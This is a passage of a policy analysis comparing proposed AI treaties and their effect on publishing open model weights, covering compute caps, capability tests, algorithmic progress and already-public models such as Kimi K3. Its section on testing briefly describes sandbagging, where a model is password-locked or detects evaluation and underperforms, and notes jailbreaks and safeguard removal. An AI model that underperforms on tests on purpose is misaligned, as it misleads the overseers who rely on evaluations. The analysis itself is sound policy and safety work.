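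The core power in this plan is to pause development rather than to restrict publication. In practice, the security audit might matter more for open release. In reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues explain that such requirements are partly a response to the risk of attackers stealing the weights. It would be strange for auditors to require a company to guard its weights and then allow it to publish them, but a treaty that left this ban implicit would invite a dispute with the first company that tried to release its weights.

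Conditional rules also depend on who has the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. The researcher Luca Righetti instead assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests clear enough to persuade the public. Righetti argues that a model that can't do the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous.

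Whether a conditional rule stops open release could depend on who bears the burden of proof. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. If developers must prove that a powerful model is safe before publishing it, and no test can prove this, the rule acts as a ban until better tests exist. If regulators must prove danger, most models will probably be released, and regulators cannot recall one that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. PauseAI's wording is closer to the stricter approach, because it allows deployment only when no dangerous capabilities are present. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty seems more permissive, because it lets development proceed unless auditors find unacceptable risk.

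Scholefield and colleagues also compare legal forms, which affect how soon a release rule could exist. Some scholars favour a framework convention as an alternative to an ordinary treaty. States first agree on broad aims and then negotiate detailed protocols, as they did with the UN's climate convention. States could join an AI convention without agreeing on open weights, then add a protocol on them if an attack or other shock changed their minds. However, they might never agree on that protocol. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who support this approach, recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with timetables.

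Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries that meet agreed standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could put pressure on a company that sells access to a closed model. It would do less to stop the release of a model as a free download, unless the law treated the download as an import.

The report by Özcan and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations deals with model weights most directly. It makes recommendations to developers, testing bodies and governments, and contains no treaty articles. Its strictest rule is that "if a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." Most models would stay openly available. If a model crossed a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could limit downloads to researchers whose credentials it had checked.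 Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting with a model without getting a copy of its weights.

These tiers would preserve some of the benefits that a complete ban would lose. But with restricted downloads, a single researcher who leaks the file or gets hacked could make the model public. Sandboxes are safer, although they rule out some uses of the weights, such as running a model on one's own machine. Özcan and colleagues accept that AI may eventually become too capable for any safe form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to the strongest models. They also hope that better ways to trace and protect models could allow more openness later.

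The safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds for these tiers, which would ideally become formal international standards. Özcan and colleagues think the formal process is too slow for now, and some of the institutes have other priorities. Until governments make the standards binding, a developer could ignore them and publish its model.

| Text | Approach | Who would run it | Wording that bears on release | Likely effect on publishing weights |
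|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Training cap with a wider ban | Yearly conference, then an agency still to be negotiated | Bans development, deployment, transfer, possession and use above the cap; no mention of weights | Forbids publishing or keeping any model above the cap, including existing ones |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Release ban and training cap | US authorities first | Urges the authorities to consider outlawing publication of powerful models' weights | Would forbid publication in the United States if adopted |
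| PauseAI, 2024 | Training cap and approval of deployment | UN-wide treaty with an international agency | Requires approval for deployment; no mention of weights | Requires permission if publishing counts as deployment |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, 2025 | Training cap | International agency with a 15-seat council | No article on publishing weights | Prevents new models above the cap; does not stop owners from publishing existing closed ones |
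| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training cap | US–China council in which each has a veto | No article on publishing weights; an appendix suggests standards for open-weight models | Same as the earlier MIRI draft, but the council could add a release ban by itself |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Conditional development | Network of AI safety institutes | Requires audits of models, security and governance; allows pauses in development | Security audits would probably make publication difficult above the threshold |
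| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Conditional release | Developers, safety institutes and governments | Opposes releasing any model that cannot be released safely | Open, restricted or no release, depending on the evidence of safety |

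## How do the proposals decide which models are too capable to publish?

Most of the proposals base their limits on the amount of computation used to train a model. The strictest would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, while the most permissive total ban starts at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Several of the best-known open-weight models of 2025 fall between those figures, so whether anyone could legally have trained them depends on the limit chosen. A few proposals base their limits on a model's abilities or risks instead.

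### Why most drafts count computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Developers know that more computation tends to produce a better model, a pattern they call a scaling law. But this pattern describes general performance, and particular abilities can still surprise them.

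Computation is also easy to count, and large runs need thousands of specialised chips that governments can track. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a white paper with a co-author from PauseAI, adds that testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. A limit on computation also restrains models whose dangers nobody has thought of.

Measures other than computation have worse problems. Scholefield and colleagues report that training data quality has no objective measure and that a model's design is hard to quantify. The number of parameters is simple to state but harder to monitor than computation.

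The argument about prediction is strong for a training cap, which has to apply before the model exists, but much weaker for a release ban. Testers can examine a finished model before a company publishes it, so a release ban could in principle use a capability threshold.

### Where the limits lie

| Proposal | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP: developers and users must show that they follow safeguards | 10^24 FLOP: banned |
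| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP: only a joint international laboratory may train the model | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP: banned for everyone |
| MIRI, both drafts | 10^22 FLOP: developers must report the run and get approval | 10^24 FLOP: banned |
| PauseAI | Approval for runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or expected ability above GPT-4: banned unless safety is guaranteed |
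| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Licences for "manageable" risk; joint laboratory only for "tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk: banned until adequate controls exist |
| EU AI Act | None based on FLOP for this purpose | 10^25 FLOP: extra duties, but no ban |

The Bilge figures come from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, proposed by Tolga Bilge, one of Miotti's co-authors on *A Narrow Path*. Miotti and Wasil also want a joint laboratory, called MAGIC. In their companion paper, MAGIC would develop models above 10^24 FLOP, but Miotti's treaty text bans models at that level for everyone.

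Unlike the rest, the EU only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. The developer can try to show that it isn't, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it is equally capable. The United States once had a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in an executive order by President Biden, but the order only required developers to report training runs above it.

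According to Scher and colleagues, the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 3 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24. All four models exceed the caps in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI drafts, and under Bilge's treaty only the joint laboratory could have trained them. All four fall below the EU's threshold and PauseAI's limit on computation.

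PauseAI's other two tests are stricter. A model breaks the limit if it fails any one of the three, and all four models do because they are stronger than the original GPT-4. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so it would also fail the parameter test, however little computation Moonshot had used.

The lower thresholds would cover even small projects. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and one of 10^24 FLOP in two years. At the same speed, the chips would reach Miotti's lower threshold in about 18 hours. The models that O'Brien and colleagues built to study data filtering each took roughly 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion training tokens). Under MIRI's November version, American and Chinese inspectors would have had to approve each one, unless the coalition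 had exempted this kind of safety research.

The definition of a FLOP also leaves some room for argument. Miotti defines it as a 32-bit operation, meaning one on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could claim that hardly any of its work counted. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting operations in whatever format the developer used, or converting them to 16-bit operations if that gives a higher total.

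### What a fixed limit allows three years later

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. The usual estimate is that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A fixed cap therefore permits better models over time:

equivalent computation today = cap × 3^years

If training becomes 27 times more efficient over three years, a developer who stays just within a cap of 10^24 FLOP could then train a model about as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Bilge's treaty would ban such a model outright. To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, governments would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, not far above the level where MIRI's monitoring begins.

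Miotti's draft is now three years old. If the threefold rate is right, a training run at the draft's cap today would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2023. That is well above the 10^25 FLOP that PauseAI uses as a sign that a model is more powerful than GPT-4.

The same trend makes training a capable model easier to hide, because it takes fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Each year, chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar as the year before. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching a given ability almost fourfold a year.

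But the threefold figure is much less certain than the calculation suggests. It comes from a study that compared hundreds of past language models and estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature still left the total below 100-fold for small models.

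Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one.

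Some of the apparent progress came from the growth in training runs, which a cap would stop, so the drift under a treaty could be slower than threefold a year. The evidence for this is limited because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models a treaty would cover. The results for large runs are therefore extrapolations.

The drift could also be faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that better post-training adds a further threefold gain each year. If the two effects simply multiply, the total is ninefold. The outcome for a 10^24 cap depends heavily on which rate is right:

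| Yearly gain | Basis | What a 10^24 run would equal after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | The 100-fold upper limit for small models in Gundlach and colleagues, spread over 11 years | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 2-fold | The 22,000-fold estimate reduced tenfold, a correction that Gundlach and colleagues cite | 8 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | The usual estimate | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 9-fold | The usual estimate plus Anthropic's figure for post-training | 7.3 × 10^26 |

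Other methods don't narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a common scale of ability and estimates how fast ability rises at a fixed amount of training computation. The estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 units on that scale a year, with a median of about 0.4.

Progress may also come in jumps. According to the study behind the threefold figure, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of normal progress. Scher and colleagues worry that regulators might get little warning of such jumps, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as training.

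### Who could change the limits

Under Miotti's treaty, the members' yearly conference would review the limits until a new agency took over. If the threefold rate is right, the cap would become three times as permissive between meetings. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work on compute thresholds Scholefield and colleagues review, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. At the same rate, the cap would then become only about 20% more permissive between revisions.

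MIRI's November version allows much faster changes. The Director-General, who runs the coalition's technical staff, can change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

Requiring both governments to agree to each reduction in the cap favours the country that wants looser limits. An unchanged cap allows stronger models every year, so a government that wants them only has to veto each reduction. A better rule might lower the cap automatically on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop. No one knows the right rate, but the cap could fall slowly at first.

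Both MIRI drafts also allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. In the later version, the technical staff can grant one unless the United States or China objects. Neither draft specifies whether the developer of an exempted model may publish its weights.

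Domestic law is usually quicker to change. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission update the 10^25 figure and add other tests without going through the full legislative process. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend giving regulators similar powers, with advice from a panel of experts. They also suggest that regulators give models a broad set of ability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one's score with less computation.

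This seems like the best use of ability tests within a training cap, because the tests would only need to track general progress, not detect every danger. MIRI would get similar information from the medium-sized runs that its technical staff monitor. Still, a test can only reveal a better training method after someone has used that method, so the threshold would need a safety margin.

### When the limits would go up

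Finke recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

A fixed period is easy to verify, but its end is little evidence that AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the five years preparing to train much larger models on the day the cap expires. Finke considers several other conditions for lifting the cap. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Governments could also ask a council of experts, but might not accept its answer.

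Another option is to require a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. In one study Finke describes, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer then opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Even a perfect result would help little in deciding whether to allow open release, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. A treaty that used this condition would need a separate condition for open weights.

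The drift also undermines the timetable. At threefold a year, a developer who obeyed a 10^24 FLOP cap would after five years have the equivalent of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, 243 times the cap. Unless governments lowered the cap, they would have relaxed much of the limit before they started discussing whether that was safe.

Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-party buying enough chips to catch up. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. After the country leaves, its companies could train models above the cap, and nothing in the agreement would stop them from publishing those models.

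### Limits based on ability or risk

Finke points out that a limit based directly on dangerous abilities might never need to be relaxed. Such a limit would also stay tied to the same level of danger as the compute needed for training changes, because a model that can break into a bank is equally dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

PauseAI leaves its list of dangerous capabilities open because the list may change. Scholefield and colleagues give a typical list, which includes hacking, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons, planning over long periods, developing AI and spreading to other computers without help. Customers pay for some of these capabilities. A model that is good at long projects and AI research is more useful but also riskier, so governments would probably disagree about where to set the threshold.

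*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sets limits by risk instead. The discussion paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, describes four levels of risk: negligible, manageable, tolerable and unacceptable. A political council would decide how much risk to accept at each level, and scientists would estimate how much each model poses. If the scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

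This divides the work sensibly, since how much risk a society should accept is not a scientific question. Cass-Beggs and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers have decades of data on reactors, but nobody can calculate a similar probability for a new AI model. A cautious estimate of the risk might therefore be so high that almost no model could be published.

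The effect on open release would start at the second level. Developers of models with "manageable" risk would need a licence, and might have to show that they can protect the weights from leaks and hackers. This would discourage open release in the same way as the security audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also expect rules against openly releasing models that could cause widespread harm, even if AI advances slowly and safety research goes well.

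### Who would do the testing

The agency PauseAI proposes would use independent testers, but developers and national governments do most of the testing now. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and has an interest in its models passing.

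*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. The scheme concentrates on hacking, and the order rejects any licence requirement. In China, a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia requires tests for extreme risks before release. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, increases its scrutiny as models cross set levels of ability.

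These schemes could supply the tests for a release ban, but they don't yet use the same pass mark. Thirty days is also a short time for testing, since the laboratory phase of Hong and colleagues' biology trial alone took eight weeks.

### Three ways a test can go wrong

A model may do worse on a test than it could. Its developer might cause this deliberately, for example by training it to answer questions about weapons badly unless the prompt contains a password. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also underperform without anyone intending it. Testers can look for hidden ability by retraining a copy of the model, which is one reason AISI wants outside auditors to have full access. Retraining makes cheating harder, but a test that finds no dangerous ability would still not prove that the model lacks it.

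Tests of the same ability may also give different results. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Larger differences in method affect results even more. GLM-5.2 compared better with closed models on AISI's short hacking tasks than on its simulated networks, and AI helped beginners much more with biology on a computer than in the laboratory. A treaty that banned models able to "help a beginner make a biological weapon" would ban or permit the same model depending on which experiment counted.

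Righetti proposes starting with convincing evidence, such as a randomised trial with beginners, and working backwards to more practical tests. This approach could justify a ban to a sceptical public. It is less useful for deciding whether each new model can be published, because a full trial takes months and a new open-weight model may appear in the meantime.

The most serious problem for open release is that people can bring out new abilities in a model after it is published. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, and used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model Alibaba had released the previous September. After less than half an hour of training on 16 H100s, the model could reason at length and did much better at competition mathematics. No test at its release would have measured this, because the method did not exist yet.

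The improvement can be just as large for dangerous abilities. If a treaty had set a limit of 50% on Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3 would have scored below it, but within about three months further post-training produced K3.1 Pro, which scored far above it. Moonshot, which did this training, has far more resources than most people who download a model, but a well-funded group could attempt something similar.

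Developers can account for some of this by retraining a copy before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but that only shows what people can do with current methods. A company can retest a closed model when a better method appears and withdraw the model if it fails. It can't withdraw open weights that others have copied, so the test before release has to cover every method that anyone will invent while copies still exist.

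Training computation is a crude guide to how much ability people might eventually get out of a model, but the amount used in the original training run is fixed at publication and does not depend on the testers' skill. This is probably the best argument for using computation even in a release ban.

### Which mistakes each threshold makes

A compute threshold bans some harmless models because it doesn't account for whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models had nearly the same FLOP count, so a rule based only on compute would treat them alike and give developers no reason to filter.

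A training-compute threshold also misses dangerous models that developers have trained efficiently, and it will miss more of them as training becomes more efficient. MIRI's low cap leaves a margin for this error, but it would have banned between 50 and 100 of the models that existed in mid-2025 had it applied when developers trained them. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would restrict some further improvements to older models.

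A capability threshold bans fewer harmless models, though it can still ban one that does well in tests but is little help in practice. The greater danger is that it allows the release of a model with abilities that testers missed or that nobody had yet elicited. Because nobody can recall open weights, a capability threshold would have to be stricter for open release than for ordinary commercial use.

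Computation thresholds and capability tests work better together. Scholefield and colleagues treat computation as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A release ban could presume that any model above a certain number of FLOP is too dangerous to publish, and let the developer argue otherwise with evidence from tests and data filtering. Regulators could also examine a smaller model if it performed unusually well. The EU makes a similar presumption, but it imposes extra duties instead of a ban on publication. The ban would still depend on tests that cannot show a model is safe, and someone would have to lower the FLOP threshold regularly.

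## What would happen to models that are already public?

If a treaty capped training at 10^24 FLOP now, people would already have copies of many models above the cap. Governments could let them keep those copies, stop websites from distributing more, make it illegal to own one, or control the computers that run them. Only MIRI's and Miotti's texts come close to specifying what would happen to these models, and they take opposite approaches.

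### Kimi K3 under four rules

Kimi K3 is a good test case because it is recent, strong and widely available. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026 for developers to download, fine-tune and deploy. The programmer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a two-terabyte drive and would take about a day and a half to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

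Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is almost certainly above MIRI's and Miotti's caps. Its model card gives 104 billion activated parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb it would pass 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens of training. Moonshot trained its predecessor, *Kimi K2*, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training K3 on as many tokens would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. K3 would need about 40 trillion tokens to reach Bilge's outright ban at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

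| Rule | Hosting site | Company that runs K3 | Person with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave published models alone | Can keep the files online | Can carry on | Can keep, use and share the file |
| Forbid hosting and distribution | Must remove the files and watch for new uploads | Can run its copy and sell access, but not pass on the weights | Can keep and use the file, but not share it |
| Forbid possession | Must delete the files, including backups | Must delete its copy and switch to another model | Must delete the file or break the law |
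| Restrict hardware | Can keep the files online | Can run K3 only where inspectors allow it | Can keep the file, but run it only on a small machine |

### Why MIRI would leave them alone

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would limit further training of old models, but not their use. They judged that governments could not feasibly stop people from using the open-weight models among the 50 to 100 models already above the draft's cap.

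The draft also treats continued use of existing models as a benefit of membership. Companies in member states could keep running these models on monitored chips, which gives countries a reason to join. A country that left would lose this benefit because it would have to give up its large groups of chips.

Leaving already public models in circulation suits MIRI's main concern, superintelligence, because older models add little to that danger as long as they can't greatly speed up AI research. It doesn't stop criminals from using a public model that is good at hacking. Scher and colleagues also note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test. They want technical staff to watch for this, but the staff would have no power to recall the model.

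Most other proposals offer little guidance on models that are already public. PauseAI's and Gladstone AI's plans and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty mainly target developers, so they would do little about copies that other people already have. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "cannot be contained" once released, which helps explain why their rules focus on the decision to release.

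### Stopping further downloads

A ban on hosting and distribution is a compromise that would slow the spread of copies without punishing anyone for past downloads. Hugging Face would have to remove Moonshot's files and the altered versions that others have uploaded. AtomicBot, for example, hosts compressed copies of K3, partly to archive them until better hardware or software is available.

A company could keep selling access to K3 but could not install the model on a hospital's own servers. A hospital that already had a copy could use it, but might have no legal way to replace it after a disk failure. Anyone without a copy by the deadline could not legally get one, so the rule would favour whoever had downloaded the most before then.

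Whether a ban applied to models that are already public would depend on its wording. Moonshot published K3 once, in July 2026, but every later download is a new transfer. A ban on "publishing" might cover only new uploads and leave the old pages online, whereas a ban on transferring weights or making them available would cover both.

### Would existing downloads become illegal?

Miotti's treaty would probably cover models that are already public, because its ban on possession has no exemption for systems that existed before the treaty. The ban would apply to every copy of K3.

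Even under the treaty, a student with K3 saved on a drive would break no law until their own country passed one. The treaty does not specify how people should delete or surrender their copies, or how long they would have to do so. A business that depended on K3 would need longer than the treaty's 60-day waiting period to move to a weaker model, so it would have to rely on its government to allow a transition period.

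Miotti's ban would also make more people's files illegal whenever members lowered the cap to offset better training methods, whereas a lower cap in MIRI's draft affects only new training. Under Miotti's ban, owners would need to know how much computation went into every model on their machines, and developers do not always publish enough information to work that out.

Owners might object that such a law is retroactive, because they downloaded the model legally. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty took effect for that state. Moonshot's publication of K3 in July 2026 would therefore not put China in breach, and no state would be responsible for downloads made that summer.

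Possession is different because it continues. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the article, explained in its commentary that a treaty applies to a situation that began earlier if it still exists once the treaty is in force. A person who downloaded K3 in 2026 and still had it in 2029 would be breaking a 2029 possession law by keeping the file. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids members to retain chemical weapons, regardless of when they made them. A possession ban is therefore not strictly retroactive, although it would be unfair to punish people who had no time to comply.

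### Controlling the computers instead

MIRI's agreement already contains most of the provisions needed for the fourth rule, although MIRI does not intend to apply them to old models. Members must move any group of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes) into a declared facility within 120 days and accept inspectors there.

The full version of K3 does not fit in 1,280 gigabytes. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Most companies that ran K3 at full quality would therefore already be under inspection, and a stricter treaty could require inspectors to forbid its use at full quality.

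They would first have to know which model was running. MIRI's checks are mainly meant to distinguish training a model from running one, which is easier than identifying the model. The draft lets technical staff ask companies to declare their work and then have it rerun as a check. This might catch a company that declared a permitted model and ran K3 instead, but it would mean much closer supervision of ordinary business use than MIRI proposes.

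Private users could avoid these controls. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, offers a version of K3 compressed to 594 gigabytes. It can run on a Mac Studio desktop computer connected to a second device with 128 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth estimates that this version is about 79% accurate and that an 861-gigabyte version is about 90% accurate. Both versions are smaller than MIRI's memory limit. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is still more than the smaller version takes up.

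Small machines are also hard to find. Despite the 120-day deadline, Scher and colleagues expect that registering groups as small as 16 H100s would take until the second year, and that governments would never register single chips. Hardware controls could keep K3 out of large data centres, which would limit how many copies an attacker could run at once, but they would do little to stop one patient person from using a compressed copy.

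### Ships, chemicals and files

Earlier treaties have made countries destroy weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships its members had to scrap. The United States and the other naval powers gave up dozens of large ships. Navies had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the first group unfit for war, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. MIRI uses the treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, but its own draft would not scrap any models.

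The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under inspection. Even with cooperative governments and known sites, destruction was slow. The original deadline was 2007, but the United States did not finish until 2023.

Both treaties worked because destroying a weapon left the world with one fewer. Deleting a copy of K3 achieves almost nothing if someone else still has one, and nobody has a list of who does. The ships and most of the chemicals also belonged to governments, which could declare them. An inspector can watch workers cut up a battleship and be sure that it is gone, but someone who deletes a file in front of an inspector may have kept another copy.

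A clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to MIRI's approach. It lets members leave in place chemical weapons that have been buried on their territory since before 1977, or that they dumped at sea before 1985. Recovering those weapons would often have been impractical or dangerous. MIRI likewise exempts models that governments can't realistically retrieve, though K3 is much easier to obtain than a chemical shell on the seabed.

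### The rush to publish before the deadline

Exempting published models gives developers a reason to publish early. American gunmakers sharply increased their production of assault weapons shortly before a 1994 federal ban that exempted existing weapons. A treaty can take years to come into force, and AI developers could move faster than gunmakers because releasing a finished model takes little more than an upload. Moonshot AI promised to release K3's weights when it announced the model in July, and did so the same month.

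The size of the rush is hard to predict. Moonshot publishes its best models within weeks anyway, so a deadline might not change its plans much. It would be more worrying if companies released models they would otherwise have tested for longer or kept closed. A government that wanted a permanent supply of open models might also encourage its companies to publish while they still could.

A company that earns its money from closed access would have little reason to publish its model as long as it could keep selling that access. Miotti's treaty would stop those sales, because the ban covers closed models too. A company about to lose its model anyway might publish it out of principle or spite, knowing that some copies would survive.

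Under MIRI's draft, developers would rush to finish their largest training runs before the agreement took effect, rather than to release models. Owners could still publish models trained before then at any time, so the only deadline would be for training.

The naval powers had a similar argument over the battleship Mutsu, which Japan commissioned a few weeks before the Washington conference opened in November 1921. The United States wanted to count it as unfinished and have it scrapped, but Japan insisted that it was complete and was allowed to keep it. In return, the United States finished two battleships it had offered to scrap, and Britain built two new ones.

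Negotiators could reduce the incentive to publish models before a ban takes effect by exempting only those published before an earlier date, such as the day talks begin. A company that published during the talks would then gain no lasting right to distribute its model. Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which limits retroactive application, would not prevent this, because a treaty can expressly apply to earlier events and, in any case, hosting a file is a continuing activity.

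An earlier cut-off date would not deter someone who released a model only so that copies would survive a ban. The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose might restrain a government from encouraging such releases, but only after it had signed. To prevent these releases, the United States and China would probably have to suspend model releases before announcing the talks. Otherwise, failed negotiations could leave more powerful models in public hands than if nobody had tried to reach a treaty.

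## Would the limits cover fine-tuned, merged and distilled models?

A training cap limits the computation used to train a model, but people can often make a finished model much more capable with a small fraction of the original computation. MIRI's drafts have a separate limit on further training, which would stop some large projects but miss most small ones. The drafts probably do not cover merging, and they leave distillation largely open. The EU has clearer rules on both, but they add duties for developers rather than forbidding anything.

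### How MIRI limits further training

MIRI's proposal would exempt Kimi K3 as an existing model, so it needs another rule to stop people from turning K3 into a much stronger model, as Moonshot did when it made K3.1 Pro.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and learning by trial and error. Post-training runs have their own limit of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main cap, and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Without this rule, Moonshot could describe further work on K3 as more pre-training and use the full 10^24 FLOP.

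For a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2, the rule of thumb gives:

tokens allowed = 10^23 ÷ (6 × 32 billion) ≈ 520 billion

That is about a thirtieth of the text used to pre-train K2. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its allowance would be only 160 billion tokens. Training by trial and error uses up the allowance faster, because the model has to generate its answers before it can learn from them, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. If those operations count, and the model learns from each token once, K2's allowance falls to about 390 billion tokens.

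A fixed limit is much looser for small models. The owner of an old model with one billion parameters could practically rebuild it by training it on almost 17 trillion more tokens, which is more than K2's entire pre-training used.

The article's wording also covers more than MIRI seems to want. Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that the 10^23 limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the article applies it to every post-training run. A company that pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and post-trained it with 2 × 10^23 would break the rule even though its total was below the main cap. The earlier draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same problem.

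### A thousand examples

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the 1,000 worked examples in s1 took at most about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, the total if all 16 chips ran at top speed for half an hour. That is less than 1/3,000 of MIRI's post-training limit, and nobody would have had to report the run.

Cheap improvements of this kind are common. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study that estimated how much extra training computation would match the effect of various methods for improving finished models. Most of the methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in computation would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

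Fine-tuning a model exactly at the 10^24 cap with 1% of its original training compute would take 10^22 FLOP, which is where MIRI's monitoring begins. A fine-tune of that relative size would reach the 10^23 limit only if the original model had taken at least 10^25 FLOP. But the gains apply to particular tests, and a fivefold gain on a mathematics test doesn't make a model five times as dangerous. Others can also add less to a model that its developer has already post-trained well.

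MIRI's limit would probably stop bigger efforts. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training a version of V3. The totals that Scher and colleagues give for the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit, though those totals are rounded, so this is a very rough estimate. If it is close, the limit would have kept DeepSeek from making R1 out of V3 in a single run, but it would not stop someone from copying part of R1's ability into another model afterwards.

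### Is averaging a form of training?

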